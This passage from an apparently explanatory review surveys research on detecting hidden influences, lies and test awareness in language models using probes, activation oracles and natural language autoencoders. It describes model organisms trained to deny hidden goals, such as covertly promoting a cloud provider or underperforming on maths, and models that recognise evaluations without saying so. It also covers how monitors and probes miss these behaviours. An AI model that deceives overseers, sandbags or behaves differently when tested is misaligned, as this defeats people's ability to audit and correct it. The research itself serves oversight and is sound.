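A failed attempt at steering doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens for linear probes that predict a number. If $\text{cov}$ is the covariance between the activations along some direction and the target, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that direction, the probe gives it the weight

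$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and, by pure chance, a covariance of 0.00011 (illustrative numbers). Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 1.1, so the meaningless direction dominates. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, they are about 0.45 and 0.001.

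Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. The probe without a penalty predicted the years best on the data used to fit it. But when they replaced one person's value along its direction with another's, the model's answers did not move towards the second person's birth decade. With a suitable penalty, the probe predicted less well, but the same swap roughly halved the error. The most accurate probe may therefore not be the best one for testing whether the model uses the information.

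### Why later reasoning may still matter

Even if a model has an early answer and uses it, the text that follows can affect its final answer. Cox and colleagues could predict models' answers to questions about anachronisms almost perfectly before the models did any reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, most answers stayed the same, but when they replaced it with a misleading argument, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

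Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in chains of thought that had led to correct answers and let the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The maths figure is not fully comparable with the others because the maths edits changed numbers and operators rather than arguments. But the same types of edit caused more wrong answers on the harder tasks than on MMLU. So even on MMLU, where much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looked performative, another model followed its written reasoning in a substantial minority of cases.

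A model can also use later reasoning to check its answer. If it finds no mistake, the probe's reading stays flat, just as it would if the model were filling space. In the Python question, the check did find a mistake, and no probe reading before step 38 would have revealed that the next steps mattered. To distinguish checking from filler, researchers have to change the text after the probe becomes confident, for instance by inserting a plausible objection, and see whether the answer changes.

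## Detecting influences and falsehoods that the text does not admit

A probe that predicts a model's answer can't show whether a hint produced that answer, or whether the model believes what it says. To train a probe to detect either, researchers need examples where they already know whether the hint influenced the answer or what the model believes. Belief is harder to establish, because a model that denies having a hidden goal is lying only if it believes it has the goal, and researchers can't check that belief directly.

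*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes the sky is some other colour. But it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex, with no sense that it is false.

### Evidence for a belief

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes to be false. Let $S$ be the statements in a model's reply and $C$ all the text before the reply. The reply contains a knowing falsehood if

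$$\text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C) \quad \text{for at least one } s \in S$$

which means that, in this context, model $M$ believes at least one of its own statements to be false. A model with mistaken beliefs can therefore utter a knowing falsehood that happens to be true. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, attribute a belief to a model if they have any one of these kinds of evidence:

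- Evidence in the context: the text clearly shows that something is true, for example because a tool the model used has reported it.
- Answers without pressure: the text contains a pressure or incentive to deny something, and the model asserts it with high probability once a minimal edit removes the pressure.
- Training: the model does well on training data that it could only have learned by taking something to be true.

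A careful reader can spot a falsehood that contradicts the context. Hollinsworth and colleagues call all other knowing falsehoods introspective, because whether the same statement is a lie depends on which model makes it.

In the Saturn case, the evidence for a knowing falsehood would be that the model usually answers Jupiter when the professor's opinion is removed from the prompt. But that opinion is also evidence about planets, so it may have changed which answer the model treats as correct.

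Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt can have this effect. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen without convincing evidence to the contrary or prompts resembling those people use to break a model's safety rules. By contrast, when they gave Gemini roles from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. A model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may therefore be lying, playing a part, or sincerely reporting a different belief.

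Evidence in the context is open to the same doubt. In one MASK prompt, the model is a US Secret Service agent guarding a facility with classified materials, and the president asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that all was secure, which contradicted the facts in its prompt, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation or meant to deceive anyone.

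Training is weak evidence if the model could have learned the behaviour as a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to run further experiments, such as making the target visibly sceptical and checking whether the behaviour adapts.

### Whether a probe reads beliefs

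Even a probe that predicts such labels perfectly may not have detected a belief. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. On this view, a model could believe something without having any single internal pattern for a probe to detect. On the rival view, a belief requires an internal structure that represents what is believed.

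The predictive view works well for animals because people know roughly what animals want. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. Nobody is sure what language models want, if anything. In a conversation, a model also only produces statements, so there are no actions to compare with its words.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that a model's internal states represent things, but argues that this alone does not make them beliefs. A belief is a representation that is correct only if it is true. Other kinds of representation have other standards. For example, an assumption made for the sake of argument is not a mistake if it turns out false. A probe that finds "Saturn" in the activations may therefore have found what the model believes, what the professor said, or what the model is about to write.

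Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it does not, for instance, rate both a statement and its negation as likely.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

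High accuracy on a test set is mainly evidence that a probe meets the first requirement. Steering experiments test use, and applying a probe to new kinds of statements tests uniformity.

### Labels from paired runs

Researchers can find out whether a hint changed an answer without deciding what the model believes. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) run each question with and without a hint, as Young did, but they hint towards each option $h$ in turn. They label each hinted response by comparing its answer, $\text{ans}_h$, with the unhinted answer, $\text{ans}_\perp$. The examples below are illustrative.

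| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | $\text{ans}_\perp \neq h$ and $\text{ans}_h = h$ | Jupiter without a hint, Saturn when the professor says Saturn |
| Aligned | $\text{ans}_\perp = h$ and $\text{ans}_h = h$ | Jupiter without a hint, Jupiter when the professor says Jupiter |
| Resistant | $\text{ans}_\perp \neq h$ and $\text{ans}_h = \text{ans}_\perp$ | Jupiter without a hint, still Jupiter when the professor says Saturn |

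A resistant response is easy to recognise from its answer. Motivated and aligned responses both end in the hinted option, so a reader who sees only the hinted run needs more than the answer to tell them apart.

They tested three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, school science, common sense and algebra. They hinted at an option by stating that an expert favoured it, placing it in an earlier reply attributed to the model, or marking it as correct in a metadata tag. The earlier reply changed the most answers and the metadata tag the fewest. The models resisted hints most often on algebra.

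The software always picked the most probable token, so each prompt had a single answer. Random sampling would cause errors in the labels. In the Saturn case, 60 of 100 hinted runs end in B, and so do 15 of 100 unhinted ones. If each hinted B is paired with a random unhinted run, 85% of them, or 51, will get the label "motivated", although the hint accounts for only about 45. Always picking the most probable token avoids these errors, but it shows only whether the answer changed, not how much the probabilities shifted.

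### Probes before and after the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained one set of probes on activations from just before the first token of reasoning and another on activations from the last token of reasoning. They used non-linear probes, which mostly did better than linear ones. To keep the probes from relying on open admissions, they left out every chain of thought that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They did not apply this filter when the hint was an earlier reply, so some of those chains may acknowledge the influence.

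For comparison, GPT-5-nano served as a chain-of-thought monitor. It read the prompt, the whole chain of thought, the answer and a description of the hint, then scored how likely the model would have been to answer differently without the hint.

The early probes, applied before the model had written anything, distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as the monitor did. The late probes beat the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and narrowly for Llama. In one case, a metadata tag moved Qwen from option A to option B on a science question. The monitor judged that the tag had played no part, while the late probe gave the response a motivated-reasoning score of 0.954. When the early probes also had to separate motivated responses from resistant ones, a harder task, their AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

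GPT-5-nano is a weak baseline because it is the smallest model in a family from 2025 and received no labelled examples, whereas the probes learned from thousands. A fairer test of whether activations hold more information than the text would use a stronger monitor, or a text classifier trained on the same labels.

A monitor or probe could also predict the label from whether the hinted option is correct. Each option was used as a hint in turn, so a response is aligned when the hint matches the model's own choice, which is often the correct option. A monitor that could solve the questions would therefore identify many motivated responses because the hinted option was wrong. A probe could do the same, without detecting the hint's influence, if the activations reflect that the hinted option looks wrong.

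The probes also have limited practical use so far. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate one for each combination of model, question set and type of hint. An auditor who already knows about the hint can instead remove it and run the model again. A probe would be most valuable for detecting influences that nobody has thought of, which these experiments do not test.

In a related experiment, they trained probes to identify which option the prompt had hinted at. For Qwen on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, a probe on layer 20 was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and 95% near the end. At the end of the reasoning, probes could identify the hinted option even when the model had chosen a different one, so they were not just detecting the model's answer.

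Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. They show this U-shaped curve for only one combination of model, questions and hint. The hint may still affect the model in the middle of the text, where the curve dips, because the model can draw on activations at the hint itself.

### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) to train their probes. It contains 163,016 transcripts in which the context or common knowledge is enough to show whether the model's last reply is false. They then tested the probes on introspective falsehoods, which a reader cannot identify from the transcript. Their most flexible probe, the axial probe, combines activations from six layers and every token of the last exchange.

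These tests used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One recommends a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, when business customers ask about renting AI chips, and denies having any such goal. A second organism, which doesn't have the goal, also denies it. The researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving two transcripts of the same form, one with a false denial and one with a true one. The axial probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on data like its training data, it caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

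No monitor that reads only the text could do this. However, the two organisms had different training, so their activations might differ for reasons unrelated to lying. Another test avoids this problem by comparing a single organism's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it doesn't have. For the Bird Labs organism, the two kinds of denial were again almost perfectly separable, with an AUROC of 0.997.

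The probe did less well on the other seven organisms, which came from Cooney and colleagues. The table gives results for five of the eight organisms and the median of all eight. The last two columns show how many lies each method caught while flagging at most 2% of honest denials.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe's AUROC | Lies caught by the probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
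| Avoids helping with requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Promotes itself over other AI systems | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes that the user is female | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms on maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |
| Median of all eight | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

Self-report means asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities it gives to "No" and "Yes". This needs no access to activations, and it did about as well as the probe overall on these organisms. The probe's near-perfect result for Bird Labs is not typical, and self-report almost matched it.

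The probe fails most clearly on the organism that underperforms at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right, because this model might not believe it has the goal when asked about it with no earlier context. When an earlier turn in the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the test included only lies for which a monitor had found the goal in the model's chain of thought. Either the model believed it had the goal and the probe missed the lie, or the model can state the goal in its reasoning without believing it, which makes the labels unreliable. Without independent evidence of belief, researchers could explain away any miss this way.

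A model's statements about itself can also depend on the situation. The Bird Labs organism has its goal only when the prompt describes the user as a business customer. For free users it behaves normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials to them, which is reasonable because those denials are more or less true. But an auditor who tested the model as a free user would miss the goal.

### False answers about a hint

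Another FIBS test resembles the Saturn case. The researchers kept an MMLU question only if the model gave the same answer in ten out of ten runs, and they treated that answer as the model's belief. The Saturn question would usually fail this filter. Since 15 of 100 unhinted runs ended in B, the chance that ten runs would all end in Jupiter is at most about 20%.

They then added a note that the answer key marked a particular option as correct. They kept only the responses that did not mention the key, and removed the chain of thought. Next they appended a question asking whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, and filled in the reply "Yes", which is false if the key had changed the answer. The probe's score was the difference between its readings for "Yes" and "No", which cancels out much of the topic's effect.

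In one example, Qwen3.5-397B had consistently chosen option C for a question about the Stone Age. When the answer key marked D as correct, the model called C a very strong candidate for the "real" answer in its reasoning but argued for D in its reply. The reasoning makes it fairly clear that the model had not changed its mind.

The axial probe detected 53% to 97% of the false replies on all but the two smallest models, with false-alarm rates of 0% to 7%. On the two smallest, its false-alarm rate was at least 20%. Self-report again did about as well as the probe on the larger Qwen models.

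In the models the researchers checked, the removed reasoning mentioned the answer key in at least 98% of the cases where the key had changed the answer. The probe therefore detected an influence that the visible reply left out but the chain of thought usually included. Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment is closer to the harder problem of detecting an influence that the chain of thought also leaves out, because they tried to exclude chains of thought that mention the hint.

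Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested Chinese models on 90 politically sensitive questions, where the models sometimes repeat official falsehoods. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. However, the test left out 81% to 92% of the answers because they were neither clearly truthful nor clearly false. The truthful answers came from 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model, so the probes may partly have learned to distinguish those questions from the rest.

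### An earlier negative result

Cooney and colleagues, at the British AI Security Institute, had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with the same organisms. They showed that the organisms held the beliefs they denied. For example, one organism that assumes the user is female used feminine forms when it translated a user's sentence into French, although it had not been trained on such tasks. The researchers also kept only lies where the chain of thought showed the belief.

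They point out that this procedure is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie, so any such test contains only lies that some method can detect. The procedure also favours a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Their monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed), where 0.5 is guessing.

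The other detectors did well when a prompt told the model to lie and badly on the trained organisms:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on factual statements under honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
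| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The factual-statement probe's results show why the threshold matters. The probe scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time (an AUROC of 0.75). But the researchers had set its threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests would exceed it, and that threshold failed to separate lies from honest answers on the organisms.

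The probes also failed for different reasons. When a prompt, instead of training, made a model hide its assumption about the user's gender, the factual-statement probe still did poorly, so it apparently could not detect this type of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training the model organism had changed the signal this probe relies on.

In the closest comparison between the two studies, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven organisms that both studies used, against 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. Reading several layers and many tokens explains at least 0.09 of the difference. The rest could come from the training data, the questions or other differences in method.

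The practical improvement is smaller. The median result across the eight organisms, catching 40% of lies with 2% false alarms, corresponds to a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.98) / 2, or 0.69, compared with 0.65 for Cooney and colleagues' best probe. The tests are not identical, but the newer probes appear to be much better at ranking answers and only slightly better at catching lies when false alarms have to be rare. The new results don't change Cooney and colleagues' conclusion that lie detectors might usefully contribute to an audit but could not support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%".

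### Probes that learn something else

A probe can learn anything that differs between its honest and dishonest examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using factual questions and prompts that told the model either to be honest or to give false answers. On new questions of the same kind, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

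The probes had apparently learned to recognise the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it. They were not detecting false answers. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction. For the two model sizes that Kumar examined, the probes detected these examples as well as they detected real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both groups.

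How well the probes worked also depended on the style of the model's answers. When Kumar told the largest model to answer in styles such as a pirate's, a poet's or a robot's, the average AUROC fell to 0.485, no better than guessing. The smaller models' probes got worse too, but by less. Larger models follow style instructions more closely, which may be why their activations changed more.

Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on four other styles. The average AUROC on the test styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the weakness came from narrow training data. But this experiment used a different layer of the largest model, where a probe without the extra training already scored 0.921 on the same four test styles. The varied data therefore added only about 0.06,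 and much of the recovery from 0.485 must have another cause, such as the change of layer. The improved probes may still be detecting the instruction to lie.

The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples where the model contradicted its own belief. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Such a probe fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, however accurate it is on the task it was trained for.

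The FIBS data include a safeguard against probes that learn to detect an instruction to lie rather than dishonesty. In many transcripts, the model gives a true or false answer, is asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and gives a reply that may also be true or false. A model that admits an earlier lie counts as honest, and one that denies having told the truth counts as dishonest. A probe that only recognises the instruction will therefore get many of these examples wrong.

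More varied training data alone may not improve a probe. Cooney and colleagues tried a more varied training set for their factual-statement probe, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Additional examples seem most useful when they help the probe distinguish lying from something that usually accompanies it.

### When false denials are rare

Experiments usually contain many lies, but an auditor may expect very few. Suppose that 1 denial in 100 is false, and that a probe performs as well as in the two-model test, with 94% recall and 3% false alarms. Out of 10,000 denials, 100 are false and the probe flags 94 of them. The other 9,900 are true, and it flags 297. The share of flags that are right is

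$$\frac{94}{94 + 297} \approx 0.24$$

so about three out of four flags are false accusations. The general formula is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

where $r$ is the recall, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the share of denials that are false. If half of all denials were false, the same probe's flags would be right 97% of the time. With the median result for the eight organisms, 40% recall and 2% false alarms, only about 17% of flags would be right at a rate of 1 in 100.

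A flag still raises the probability of a lie from 1% to 24%, which may justify a closer look at the model but does not establish that the model lied. At 94% recall, half of the flags would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell from 3% to about 0.95%.

Small errors in setting a probe's threshold can greatly change how many deceptive replies it catches. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of the average score for each reply. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

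## Translating activations into sentences and comparing them with the text

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, so they have to suspect an influence before they can look for it. An activation verbalizer, which describes activations in sentences, can reveal an influence that nobody suspected.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran a verbalizer over five such conversations. The eventual language appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. In the Russian case, "Russian" appeared before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. The researchers began to suspect the training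 data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about another model's activations. Its input is a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). The software adds the other model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders, and the oracle writes an answer. The paper reports that oracles could recover facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when those facts were absent from the input text.

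Oracles did poorly on a case much like the Saturn question. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested an oracle on moral dilemmas where a user's stated preference reliably changed Qwen3-32B's answer, while the chain of thought justified the new answer without mentioning the preference. The oracle distinguished runs with the preference from runs without it with an AUROC of only 0.60, which is compatible with guessing in a test of 20 prompts. On a range of reasoning problems, 49.4% of the oracle's answers were vague or generic.

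Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) later improved the oracle's training data and gave it more layers to read in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They describe the resulting oracle as substantially more usable but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree. It also discusses asking multiple-choice or yes/no questions instead of open ones.

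A question can still suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may output "yes" because that is a plausible answer. A verbalizer that receives no question doesn't get this cue.

### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation without a question. It consists of a verbalizer and a second model, the reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training works as follows:

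1. Run the target model on a large amount of text. Record its activation $h$ at one token in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give $h$ to the verbalizer, a copy of the target model, in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give $z$ to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer where $h$ came from. It produces a vector $AR(z)$.
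4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring $AR(z)$ closer to $h$, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to small errors.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

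$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.70 (illustrative numbers). The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation between activations did not survive the round trip.

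The loss does not require the verbalizer to write readable English, and in some early experiments its text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of the text before each activation, and then penalised the verbalizer for straying from that style. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, with instructions to focus on what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the verbalizer learned to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses.

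The researchers tested for a private code between the two models by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Researchers usually look for remarks in the chain of thought such as "this may be a test", but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues cite figures from the British AI Security Institute in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time, while spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A falling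 rate of mentions therefore doesn't show that a model recognises fewer tests. But the later question may have prompted the model to realise it had been tested.

Researchers can use an NLA to check whether a model recognizes a test while it is still responding. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

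To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description at each. A grading model then checked every description for signs that the model recognised a test, and one positive description was enough to flag the whole transcript. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these results:

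| Source of the transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, the model's suspicion never appeared in its text. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten, the text contained no acknowledgment of a test.

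The percentages depend heavily on the rule that a transcript is flagged if at least one of 50 descriptions is positive. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of being positive, the rule would flag 26% of transcripts. Comparing the percentages with those from real use is more informative, although ordinary conversations differ from programming tasks in many ways. Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, is a closer comparison. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts there, both about designing tests. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be as high as 14%, which is still well below 26%.

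A flag may also mean only that the model recognised a familiar kind of problem, without suspecting that anyone was watching how it behaved. For example, one SWE-bench description that counted as positive mentioned that the text was consistent with the benchmark's format.

The method also missed some cases where the model recognized a test. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA descriptions showed this recognition in fewer transcripts than the text did, apparently because they covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of a test often did not reflect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

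### Checking without knowing the truth

Researchers can't directly observe whether Opus 4.6 recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make recognition more or less likely. They compared tests with real traffic and had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from a chemist who had just made it in the lab. The share flagged for test recognition fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though several of the differences could have been due to chance.

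The researchers also steered the model towards or away from recognising a test, using the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that did not. The flagged share changed as expected on all six tests they tried. This is weaker evidence because they added the test-related direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The result shows that the NLA can detect that direction when it is present, but not that the unsteered model had it.

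Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that none of the three checks establishes that the model believes it is being tested. The checks show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but a state that responded only to artificial wording or benchmark formatting would differ in the same way.

Probes face a similar problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model it examined. But the labels on those prompts record their source, and a model may mistake a test prompt for an ordinary one.

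Donnelly and colleagues built a model that provides the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. On MMLU questions, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers, while only 17% of the chains of thought noted that the question looked like a test. Ten linear probes, an activation oracle and a method that reads likely words from activations all failed to predict the sign reliably. The study did not include NLAs, so it doesn't show whether they would do better. The sign is also an imperfect label for suspicion of a safety test, because it appeared in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when the prompt did not announce an evaluation.

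### Editing a description to change the model

A stronger check is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and put both versions through the reconstructor. The difference gave a direction for steering:

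$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd. The experiment shows that the part of the activation described as a planned rhyme can affect the rhyme. It does not show that the rest of the description was accurate.

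In a second experiment, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. This produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. The edit didn't name an odd number, so it could not have worked just by promoting a particular word.

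Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the state affects the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

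Other methods can check a description without relying on the reconstructor. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

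### Invented details and copied text

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. The description of the carrot rhyme included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Readers can easily catch this kind of confabulation by checking the text, but they can't check a claim that the model meant to deceive that way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions were more often correct about broad themes than about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean history, an NLA might correctly identify the dynasty but name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Both patterns were found in claims about the text and may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

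A description can also be correct because the verbalizer has recovered the words around the activation, which is called text inversion. The released oracles were trained extensively to do this, since about 600,000 of their million or so training examples asked for words near a given position. To test for text inversion, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compared runs in which a problem was complete with runs in which some information was missing, using neutral phrases that occurred in both, such as "No, because it's a". The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 pairs, so it seems to have relied on the words and failed to detect the difference in the model's state.

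*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) replaced the verbalizer with a method that reconstructed the input text from the activations and gave only that text to an ordinary language model. This method did about as well as the verbalizer on most tasks, so good answers on those tasks are poor evidence that a verbalizer extracts anything beyond the input text.

NLAs sometimes copy text as well. Their descriptions are too short to reproduce a long context, but copying a few recent words may be enough for a high score. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a version that reads 12 neighbouring activations at once. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description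 reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

The best evidence against text inversion comes from models that conceal different words while reading the same text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues used copies of four models, with each copy fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". At positions where the copies had read identical text, the NLA's description named the right secret word 12% to 25% of the time and a different copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Copying the text can't explain that difference. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues also recovered the secret word for most such models by describing the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's.

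These experiments show that a description of a model's activations can contain information that is absent from the text. However, a secret word trained into a model may be much easier to detect than the effect of one hint.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a description that draws on the activation may be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a state that occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", described as the model deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words identifies the state, and may be enough for the reconstructor to reproduce it. If the description instead said the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction. An accurate reconstruction therefore shows that a description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly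 explains what the activation does.

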